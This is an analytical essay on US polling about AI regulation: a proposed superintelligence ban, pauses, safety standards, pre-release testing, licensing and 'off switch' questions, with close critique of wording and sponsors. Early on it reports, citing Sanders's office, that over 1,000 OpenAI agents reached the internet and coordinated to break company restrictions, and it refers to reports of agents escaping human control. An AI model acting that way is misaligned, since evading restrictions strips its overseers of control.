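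Much then depends on who decides that the technology is safe. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all promised to halt or pause development if their safeguards fall short. A respondent who trusts these promises could choose "only after confirming that it is safe" and be content with the companies' own tests, while another could choose the same answer but want a legal ban until an international scientific body decides that the technology is safe.

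Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations and national regulators were the most popular answers overall, but people with low knowledge scores put technology companies first. The 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe therefore probably include some people who want no new law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

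On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders's office cited recent cases in which companies had lost control of their systems. In July, for example, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

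The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its release on September 23. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill itself refers to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’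 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

A definition that includes matching human performance comes close to what Bryson Gillette called expert-level AI, which only 17% of adults would ban forever. It might also cover products that companies already sell. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals human reasoning. People who support banning a future superhuman machine do not necessarily support banning systems like Astra.

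### The Data for Progress poll

The polling firm Data for Progress published a poll on the bill on September 9, six days after the announcement. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

Common Dreams describes the proposal as a temporary pause on advanced AI development combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence, but does not quote the question. It is therefore unclear how Data for Progress defined superintelligence, or whether voters read Sanders's name, the prison terms or an argument against the bill. His name could have changed the Republican figure. Only 7% of voters took neither side, while 17% were unsure in Verasight's poll on a pause and 24% in *AI Principles*. One reason may be that the subject had been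 in the news, but Data for Progress may also have made it harder to answer "not sure".

The question combined a pause and a ban, so the 68% does not show how many people support either one. If voters support a package only when they like both parts, at least 68% favor each. But if liking one part is enough, the same result could come from a public in which 34% want only the pause and a different 34% want only the ban. The pause could account for nearly all of the support, since a pause on its own drew 67% in Verasight's poll and 64% in the Future of Life Institute's. A split-ballot experiment with the pause alone, the ban alone and the combination could have measured support for each.

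The timing may also have raised support, since the poll came out after weeks of reports about AI agents escaping human control. The day before its release, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence, though the resignation probably came too late to affect most of the answers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10%. Support for a six-month pause slipped quickly in April 2023, so it would be unwise to treat a single poll from early September 2026 as a measure of lasting support.

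### Asking about superintelligence alone

In another survey at the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligent AI without including a pause in the question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over such a system. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

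This is some of the clearest evidence on superintelligence itself, but it measures disapproval of what companies are doing, and a person can disapprove without wanting a law. The reported question also had no option like "only once it is safe", so people who would accept superintelligence on that condition may have answered as opponents. If opinion was still divided as it was in the 2025 survey, the 58% who were opposed would have to include roughly four in five of these people, as well as the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI. The public may also have become more hostile to superintelligence in the intervening year, and the two surveys cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

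| Poll | What respondents were asked to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | A ban on AI smarter than humans | 62.9% in favor |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Superhuman AI, significantly better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% never, 34% only once safe |
| *AI Principles*, February 2026 | A ban on superintelligence, undefined, until science and the public approve | 69% agree |
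| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | 68% in favor |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |

The results that combine different views, or allow for a later change of mind, are mostly between 60% and 69%. The lowest figure by far comes from the only question that offered "never" and "only once safe" as separate answers. Separating these answers seems to have mattered more than how precisely a poll defined superintelligence, although no pollster in the table tested the effect of the definition directly.

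### How politicians responded

These majorities have not persuaded many leading politicians to support a ban. When the institute's statement came out in October 2025, the White House had little sympathy for its concerns. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar released their bill, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". ABC News considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, even though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it.

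Democrats were mostly evasive. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu 2026) reports that the party's progressives wanted its presidential candidates to prioritize the ban. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates about Sanders's call for companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, and about half did not reply. Hardly anyone criticized it either, which suggests that they saw some risk in opposing a popular idea. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

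Other politicians proposed milder measures, such as Representative Ro Khanna's call for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Roll Call reports that even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, preferred "a more measured approach", though it praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously. Mandatory inspections and standards may be closer to most voters' first choice than a ban, so politicians who decline to support the ban are not always going against public opinion.

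Politicians also have little reason to fear losing votes over the issue. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that people said they cared about (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who lost a race for Congress after the AI industry made him a leading target. The result is more credible because his group would presumably have liked AI to rank higher.

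## Standards, a ban or no rules: the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey

In the polls on pauses and superintelligence, support seemed to depend on which other policies people could choose, but most of the comparisons involved different pollsters, dates and samples. A survey that the AI Policy Institute ran on June 10–11, 2026 is a better test because it asked the same 1,007 likely voters about three policies, two at a time. When support for a policy changed between questions, the main difference was the alternative offered.

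The institute recruited respondents from opt-in web panels supplied by Cint Exchange. It weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The institute is not a neutral pollster, since its *Help us Advocate for Government Action on AI* describes it as a "research and advocacy think tank" that aims to reduce extreme risks from AI.

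### Three policies in pairs

Respondents read a short description of each policy. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, the companies producing them would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", which the institute's report calls mandatory standards, companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. Respondents read that these measures would address the dangers of people using AI to create bioweapons and of AI evading human control.

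The third policy, labeled a ban, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones. Companies could build them only after further research had proved them safe. This policy is much closer to the open-ended pauses in earlier polls than to a permanent ban on superintelligence. It is also broader than a superintelligence ban because it would stop even modest improvements on today's systems.

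| Pairing | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Voters preferred standards by wide margins in both pairings that included them. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no rules and 21% when it was standards, although the survey described the ban in almost the same words each time. A campaigner could therefore cite the survey as evidence that nearly two-thirds of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent could cite it as evidence that only a fifth do.

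According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the whole sample answered all three questions, so at least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Only 13% were unsure when choosing between the ban and standards, so at least 29% chose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban.

The ban was listed second when the alternative was no regulation and first when the alternative was standards. People tend to favor options near the top of a list, so if respondents saw the published order, being listed first should have helped the ban, but its support still fell by two-thirds.

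The three results also make it possible to estimate which policy each voter liked best. Suppose that voters saw the policies as running from loose to strict, with standards in the middle. Those who liked no regulation best would then prefer standards to a ban, and those who liked a ban best would prefer standards to no regulation. This gives

no regulation as first choice = 8%

a ban as first choice = 21%

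standards as first choice = 78% − 21% = 57%, or 66% − 8% = 58%

The two estimates for standards come from different questions but agree to within a point, which suggests that most voters did see the policies this way. When standards weren't an option, the ban gained 42 points and no regulation gained 9. So voters who liked standards best preferred a ban to no regulation by more than four to one, but two-thirds of the 63% who chose the ban would rather have had standards. The AI Policy Institute similarly reads the 63% as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for a ban.

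Democrats and Republicans were closer on standards than on the ban. The institute reports that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation. Its crosstabs show a 17-point gap when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban. The institute nevertheless calls partisan differences negligible and says the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls.

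### Other polls with the same choices

The institute had already asked about the same pairings in January 2026, in a poll of 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts. In the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 81% to 8%, standards to a ban by 64% to 22%, and a ban to no regulation by 62% to 20%. The June results were therefore not a fluke of one sample. The earlier poll does little to show whether the descriptions were fair, though, because the institute used nearly the same ones both times.

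The Greek Courier (2026) reports that Americans polled by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, much as in the AI Policy Institute's survey. But when the choice was between a ban and unregulated development, 30% favored the ban and 34% favored continued development. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the ban beat unregulated development by 46 points.

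One likely reason is that a ban on further research sounds permanent, and perhaps self-defeating if research is how people would learn to make AI safe. The AI Policy Institute's ban was temporary, and research was meant to end it. The institute also described no regulation in unattractive terms, saying that companies would face no additional rules while users took all the blame. The preference for regulation over a ban holds up across polls from two sponsors, but the 63% preference for a ban over no rules does not.

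### Local data centers

The AI Policy Institute repeated the exercise with new data centers "in your community". Voters compared three options in pairs: keeping the centers out, allowing them with no AI-specific regulation, and allowing them with guardrails on the AI systems. They preferred keeping the centers out to allowing them without AI-specific regulation by 57% to 21%. But they preferred allowing them with guardrails to the identically worded ban by 47% to 38%. They also preferred guardrails to no AI-specific regulation by 73% to 6%.

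The ban on data centers kept two-thirds of its support when a regulated option replaced the unregulated one, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only a third. The guardrails may explain the difference. They applied to the AI but did nothing about electricity prices, water or noise, so people who opposed data centers on those grounds had no reason to change their minds.

It is also unclear which guardrails persuaded the people who did switch. As described in the question, they "could include" safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. Some of the 19-point drop may therefore reflect concern about jobs. Some people may also have chosen the ban over unregulated centers mainly to object to unregulated AI. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026)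 found 61% opposed to a local data center in a summer survey that didn't pair the question with AI rules, so many people object to data centers without that prompt.

The institute overstated the result in its publicity. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) refers to "majority support" for a data center with guardrails. A regulated center won a majority of voters only when the sole alternative was an unregulated one. The institute's figures of 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accepting a regulated center come from the same question. When voters could choose to keep data centers out, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and Republicans favored the regulated center by 54% to 29%.

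### Eight questions about federal oversight

The AI Policy Institute also compares eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, including the one that offered a choice between standards and no regulation. Five were forced choices, and three asked whether respondents supported or opposed a policy. Majorities favored oversight on all eight, ranging from 59% to 78%.

| Oversight proposal | Alternative offered | For oversight | Against |
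|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| More focus on safety review | More focus on AI opportunity, with no new review requirements | 69% | 19% |
| Formal safety review, compared to the review of new drugs | Companies test their own models, and government acts mainly after problems occur | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
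| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | None | 71% | 13% |
| A formal safety review before release | None | 65% | 19% |
| Government testing for national security risks | None | 59% | 23% |

In the forced choices, support for oversight fell as the alternative became more reasonable. Oversight got 78% against a policy with no safety provisions, and between 62% and 68% when the alternative included some checking, either by the companies themselves or through voluntary government review. The differences between neighboring rows are too small to mean much on their own, but the 16-point difference between the first and last forced choices is unlikely to be due to chance.

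The question at the bottom of the range described an existing arrangement in which government experts test AI models before release. It also quoted critics who said this could give government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. The 78% question, at the top of the range, included no criticism of standards and did not mention the government. It described standards that would address bioweapons and loss of control, while the testing question mentioned only that experts would check for dangerous capabilities.

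Distrust of the Trump administration, which would run the government's tests, may also have lowered support for testing among Democrats. Only 56% of Democrats supported it, compared with 65% of Republicans, but 72% of each party supported the bill in Congress requiring safety tests.

Another possible reason is that the testing question came before all the other AI questions. The institute's question on export controls had the same wording in January and June. In January it was the first AI question, and 50% supported limiting the sharing of AI technology with adversary nations. In June it followed ten other AI questions, and 64% did. The samples differed and five months had passed, so question order may not explain the rise. But support for cybersecurity requirements for AI companies, which the institute also asked about in the same words both times, rose by only two points.

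The institute says it used split-sample experiments to test several framings, but its crosstabs show essentially the whole sample answering each of the eight questions. Without randomly assigned groups to compare, the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of question order and of real differences between the policies. The range of 59% to 78% is best read as support for oversight under a variety of conditions, not as a measurement of wording effects.

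### The "off switch" and other statements about control

The survey's most popular statement was that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Eighty-six percent of respondents agreed, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, while 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Nearly as many (84%) agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

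These questions asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. People tend to agree with statements put to them, which has probably raised all three figures. The Sentience Institute's paired statements showed a four-point bias of this kind, but even a bias several times larger would leave a big majority in favor of the off switch. The AP-NORC poll, which Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports, used a question that did not push people to agree and found similar support for human control of AI, at about 8 in 10 adults.

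The 86% therefore shows that hardly anyone objects to the idea of being able to shut AI down. It can't show which law people would accept, because the statement did not specify a mechanism. The institute describes several possibilities:

- Governments could control access to the specialized chips that run AI, for example through licensing.
- Companies could cut off users' access to a model or restrict what it can do.
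- Operators could shut off a data center's power or network connection.

These versions would affect different people and have very different downsides. A company might say it already has an off switch because it can cut the power to its own data centers. A strict guarantee might stop developers from publishing models for anyone to download, since nobody can reliably shut down copies on other people's computers. Many of the 86% might oppose that, and others might think the first version would achieve little.

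Voters can agree with a policy and still not choose a similar one over an alternative. The statement about AI smarter than humans says that companies should wait until they can demonstrate control, and 82% of voters agreed with it. Only 21% chose the ban when it was paired with standards, although the ban would also make companies wait, in this case until research had proved more powerful systems safe. At least 61% of voters therefore agreed with waiting but did not choose the ban a few questions later.

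These answers can be consistent. AI smarter than humans is a narrower category than AI more powerful than today's, and "should not build" does not necessarily mean that building it should be a crime. Some voters may also have thought that the standards would keep AI under control, as their description suggested. The agree-disagree question is a good way to find out whether people reject a principle, but pollsters have to offer an alternative law to learn whether people would choose a particular law that applies it.

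### Proposals with a stated downside

Besides the eight questions on oversight and one on state laws, the AI Policy Institute asked about five proposals and gave an argument for and against each.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers of powerful AI | 70% | 14% |
| Protection for AI company employees who report safety risks or legal violations | 69% | 14% |
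| Limits on sharing AI software and hardware with adversary nations | 64% | 16% |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal office that tests AI models | 64% | 17% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |

The last proposal drew less support than any of the eight oversight questions, with 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in favor. The opponents' argument was that China and other adversaries would continue developing AI without restrictions, and that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies. Either point could have reduced support, as could a general dislike of international agreements. The result is a reason to doubt that the huge majorities for "careful" development would hold if only one side had to be careful, but even here supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

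By 71% to 17%, voters also put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. People can use that goal to argue for either strict rules or faster development, so the result is hard to interpret. Fifty-six percent of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited. Seventy-four percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that does not show that it would affect their own vote.

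### Objections and safeguards

The AI Policy Institute, which sponsored the survey, has a clear interest in the result. It tells donors that much of its work concerns the risk of losing control of AI, and that it uses polling to show politicians what voters want. The standards option mentioned that same risk. Presenting standards between a ban and no rules also makes them look like a moderate compromise, which helps an organization that wants Congress to pass them.

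The survey's best safeguard is that the institute published the full wording of every question and detailed results, so anyone can check its claims. Some of them are inaccurate. The institute says in its report that the central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached" and that the forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection. But the three main pairings include no objection to standards and don't mention what standards would cost.

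The panel is a smaller problem for the main result. The Pew Research Center warns that respondents who don't answer in good faith seriously damage the data in some polls, and that opt-in polls can be especially misleading about young people and Hispanic adults. The institute's sample included only 55 Hispanic voters, who make up 11% of the weighted results, so each of them counts about twice. Its findings about voters under 35, half of whom preferred required review to voluntary review, also call for caution. But random clicking tends to even out the answers, so it could not have produced a 78-to-8 result. It matters more for a close result, such as the 47% to 38% on data centers.

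One objection to the survey is that one side wrote the options, and neither YouGov's 2023 repeat of the institute's questions nor the January poll resolves it. "Guardrails" has positive connotations, and few people would defend "no regulation" in the terms the institute used. Under the standards option, models would "have to incorporate" protections against bioweapons and loss of control. A voter who takes this at face value has little reason to want a ban. The 66% to 21% result therefore shows that people prefer effective standards to a ban, but not what they would choose if they doubted that the standards would work.

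Support for standards would probably have been lower than 78% if the question had mentioned their costs, but other questions suggest that a majority would still favor them. Four of the eight oversight questions mentioned red tape or slower innovation, and support on those ranged from 59% to 71%. The Greek Courier reports that roughly two-thirds of respondents in the Searchlight poll wanted the government to regulate AI for safety and privacy even if this slowed American development compared with China's.

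## Safety testing and licensing before release

The "standards" in the AI Policy Institute's survey left open who would check the models and whether anyone could stop a release. Many polls on safety testing have the same gaps, so a headline about support for testing may refer to any of four policies:

- Voluntary testing, where companies decide whether to test a model or let government experts examine it.
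- Required testing by the developer, where the law makes a company test its own model.
- Government testing, where officials or outside experts they approve run the tests.
- Licensing, where a company needs the government's permission before it can release a model.

The policies differ in who runs the tests and in what happens when a model does badly. If the law only requires a company to test its own model, the company could find a serious problem, report it and still release the model. A licensing board could refuse permission to release a model based on the company's evidence, without running any tests itself.

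### Which policy each poll measured

The AI Policy Institute has polled on most of these policies. Its early results appear in *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* and *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* covers a poll of 1,228 people that the institute ran for the publication in January 2025. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published a poll of 2,000 adults, the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*.

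| Poll | Proposal | Type of policy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, December 2023 | Testing requirements for powerful models | Required testing, tester not named | 64% | Not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Safety measures, plus certification by a government board before release | Licensing | 80% | 24% for self-regulation |
| Transformer, January 2025 | Safety measures, plus approval by a government board before release | Licensing | 73% | 7% for no regulation |
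| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Companies must prove their systems are safe before release | Required proof, judge not named | 76% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A bill making companies run safety tests before release | Required testing by the developer | 71% | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | An existing arrangement in which companies let government experts test models | Voluntary testing | 59% | 23% |

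The institute says voters had to choose among four approaches in the 2024 question, but 80% and 24% add up to 104%, so these figures can't be the shares of voters who each picked one.

In the January 2025 poll, 74% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the option with a government board, and 20% of all respondents were unsure. But that option combined safety rules with a requirement for the board's approval. Someone who wanted the rules without the board could only choose both, choose no regulation or say they were unsure. The 73% is therefore good evidence that people will accept licensing when the alternative is no rules, but weak evidence that they prefer it to a milder rule.

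Demand Progress asked whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before release, but did not specify who would judge the proof. A respondent could have pictured a federal agency with the power to block a release, or a company publishing its own test results. In the published order, the question came right after one about whether people might use AI to develop weapons or blackmail users, which may have raised support.

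Support was lower when Demand Progress presented a trade-off between oversight and speed. Asked to choose, 54% of adults preferred more government oversight even if it meant slower progress, 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. At least 22% of adults therefore wanted companies to prove safety but did not choose more oversight when it could slow progress. Some of them may have thought companies could prove safety without much government involvement.

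### The University of Maryland study

Most of these respondents gave a first reaction to a short question. The *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, instead began by briefing 3,610 registered voters, recruited from opt-in panels in February 2024, on what AI can do, its benefits and the concerns about it. For the main proposal, voters then read five arguments for and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each one was before saying whether they favored the proposal. According to the full report, experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text to check that it was balanced and used the strongest arguments available.

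The proposal covered new AI programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan, a job or coverage for medical treatment. Each program would have to pass tests run by the government or a government-verified third party. The tests would check for legal compliance, privacy, security and unintended bias, and a program that failed would not be approved for general use. The proposal combines government testing with licensing, but it applies to certain uses of AI and not to frontier models as such, so a powerful chatbot that could help someone build a weapon might never need a test.

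In the end, 81% of voters favored the proposal and 19% opposed it. Support was 88% among Democrats, 76% among Republicans and 71% among independents. The Program for Public Consultation repeated the exercise with adults in the summer of 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and 79% were in favor. Many people in both surveys had found the opposing arguments convincing.

| Argument against testing before release | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 |
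|---|---|---|
| Government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem, because caution hurts innovation and raises prices | 51% | 60% |
| Industry can develop tests faster, and has already promised to | 59% | 64% |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 56% | 62% |
| Companies have good reason not to harm their customers | 49% | 59% |
| Federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build in their own bias | 66% | 69% |

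The supporting arguments did better, convincing 81% to 87% of voters in 2024 and 77% to 84% of adults in 2025. In 2024, the two arguments most often rated "very convincing", at 54% each, described specific abuses, one by a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud and the other by health insurers using AI to reject claims. A general warning that AI could harm millions in ways nobody can yet anticipate got 40%. An argument about biased AI got 39% despite including a concrete example from bank lending, mainly because only 30% of Republicans found it very convincing.

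Support that survives counterarguments is stronger evidence because any serious bill will face them. Companies and trade groups that oppose testing will warn voters about its effects on innovation, prices and bureaucracy, and voters who have never considered those points may change sides. The Maryland respondents had considered them, and the last argument they read before deciding was the opponents' most convincing one, that testing would give bureaucrats too much power.

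However, rating an argument as convincing is only weak evidence that someone supports its conclusion. In 2025, 83% were convinced by the argument that government shouldn't just react after harm has occurred, and 60% by the argument that it should intervene only once a problem is clear. At least 43% must have found both convincing, although the two contradict each other. Republicans found all five opposing arguments more convincing in 2025 than in 2024, but their support for the proposal rose from 76% to 84%. People may be recognizing that an argument is reasonable, or they may tend to agree with whatever they read.

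Acquiescence is unlikely to explain the final majority. It is usually strongest among less educated people, but in 2025 support was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among those with a high school education or less. Support was lowest among independents, at 63%. Nearly half of them had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

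The 81% and 79% still somewhat overstate support. Almost no answers were recorded as refusals or "don't know", so people without a firm view were counted as either for or against. Before the final question, the researchers also asked voters to rate the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". In 2024, 71% rated it above 5, so at least a tenth of the sample favored the proposal while finding it no better than tolerable. Around 70% is a safer estimate of how many people liked it.

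The researchers asked people for their verdict only after they had read the arguments, so the study can't show how many minds the arguments changed. Reading a few paragraphs once also puts less pressure on people's opinions than a real campaign, in which advertisements are repeated and party leaders take sides.

### A federal agency and a government-designed test

The same researchers asked about testing again in 2026. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), released in July, combines a national survey of 2,509 adults from February with surveys of 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. The questions briefly described the policies but apparently gave no arguments, so comparing the results with those of the earlier surveys shows roughly whether the arguments in the earlier surveys reduced support.

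| Proposal | 2024, after arguments | 2025, after arguments | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Disclosure to the government of how the AI was trained | 72% | 74% | Not reported |
| A new federal agency for AI | 74% | Not asked | 80% |

Support for testing was not clearly higher in 2026, as it should have been if counterarguments had greatly reduced it. Support for the agency rose six points, and that proposal had the most obvious argument against it. In 2024, 51% found it convincing that a new agency would duplicate existing ones and stifle innovation, and 61% that a single agency would be easier for corporations to influence. But the 2024 survey covered registered voters rather than all adults, and opinion may have changed in two years.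 Republican support for the agency rose from 68% to 79%, and Democratic support from 81% to 85%. Rethink Priorities also found a party difference on a federal regulator in 2023.

In 2024 and 2025, people read no arguments specifically about the audit proposal, but they read the proposal right after the debate on testing. In the competitive states and districts, support for it ranged from 58% to 77%, compared with 71% to 85% for the test and 75% to 83% for the agency. Some of that spread is chance, since the smallest district samples had only 400 people.

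News coverage made the test sound broader than it was. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes it as a test "to ensure that AI models are safe". As in the earlier surveys, the question was about programs that make decisions on matters such as insurance claims, loans and hiring, and the test would look for privacy problems and bias. The result suggests that people accept the principle of testing before release, but it doesn't show that 78% want the government to test frontier models for the ability to help build weapons or escape human control.

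In *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the Program for Public Consultation reports that majorities of both parties nationally agreed on 106 policies. But the researchers picked the questions because earlier surveys had already found bipartisan support. The results for individual policies are still useful, but the count of 106 is weak evidence of how often Democrats and Republicans agree in general.

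Another poll found almost the same support for a regulator. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for the Harvard Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That result is about who should regulate, and such an agency could run tests, issue licenses or do neither. The word "bipartisan" also makes it easier for people who distrust the party in power to say yes.

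### Does support fall as the rules get stricter?

Stricter rules on testing and licensing mostly poll better than looser ones. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In the 2024 Maryland study, the strictest rule for companies, a test that a program had to pass before release, was more popular than audits or disclosure. Disclosure, which would not keep any product off the market, had the least support of the three.

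Disclosure may have drawn less support than testing because it drew attention to government access to private information. In 2025, 66% were convinced by the argument that letting the government look into a company's AI whenever it wants conflicts with the Constitution, and 59% by the argument about leaks and intellectual property. These objections have little to do with how much the rule would restrict AI. The researchers also always presented the test first, so the order could account for some of the difference.

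Transformer's January 2025 poll allows a similar comparison within one sample. While 73% accepted approval by a government board, only 56% wanted Congress to authorize the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office that tested models with the companies' cooperation. Among Republicans, support was 74% for the board and 48% for the institute. Authorizing an existing office is a far smaller step than giving a board power over every release, but many people had probably never heard of the institute, and large numbers in both parties were unsure. An unfamiliar name may therefore reduce support more than strict terms do. However, the question format also differed, because the alternative to the board was no regulation, which hardly anyone wants.

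Some evidence suggests that adding a licensing board modestly reduces support for standards. In an AI Policy Institute poll in January 2025, people preferred standards with a board to no regulation by 73% to 7%. When the institute offered standards without a board in 2026, the split was 81% to 8% in January and 78% to 8% in June. Opposition was no higher with the board, but more people were unsure. The gap may be partly due to timing, because people were probably more willing to accept any restriction by 2026. The share who preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation rose from 48% in January 2025 to 63% in June 2026.

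Bureaucracy doesn't seem to put many people off either. In the 2024 Maryland study, 77% of voters favored one of the most bureaucratic proposals, an international agency with the power to inspect large-scale AI projects (Program for Public Consultation, *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This question is also closer to frontier models than the one on testing, because the agency's rules would ensure that humans can always shut large AI programs down. But voters were choosing only between having the agency and not having it. When Fox News made voters choose in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

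None of these pollsters asked people to choose between licensing and required testing without a government veto, the choice most likely to divide legislators who already agree on some regulation. The polls show that most people will accept licensing, but not how many would still want it if a company could release its model after passing its own tests.

### Comparing AI with new drugs

Supporters of licensing often compare it to drug approval, which people know and mostly take for granted. The analogy could raise support by making an unfamiliar policy easy to picture, or lower it by reminding people of long delays. No pollster here tested this by randomly splitting a sample, but three less controlled comparisons suggest the effect is small.

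In the 2024 and 2025 Maryland surveys, all respondents read that testing AI would resemble testing new drugs. The program's published description for 2026 does not include this comparison, and support was about the same. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, a formal safety review drew 68% with the drug comparison and 65% without it, although only the first question was a forced choice. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports the 68% as support for a review without mentioning the alternative. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, regulating advanced AI like pharmaceuticals was about as popular as slow, heavily regulated development.

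Many people are also open to the objection that the comparison is wrong. The first opposing argument in the Maryland study included the claim that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs" because they mostly do tasks that humans used to do. The share who found the argument convincing rose from 51% to 60% in about a year and a half, though the argument also covered costs and innovation. Support for testing barely changed over that time, so it probably doesn't depend on people accepting the comparison.

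### Wanting a regulator without trusting the government

In February 2026, 80% of adults told the Maryland researchers that they favored a federal AI agency, while 67% told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures are right, at least 47% of adults favor a new agency but doubt that the government will regulate AI well. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports distrust beyond AI, with less than half of adults trusting information from government agencies.

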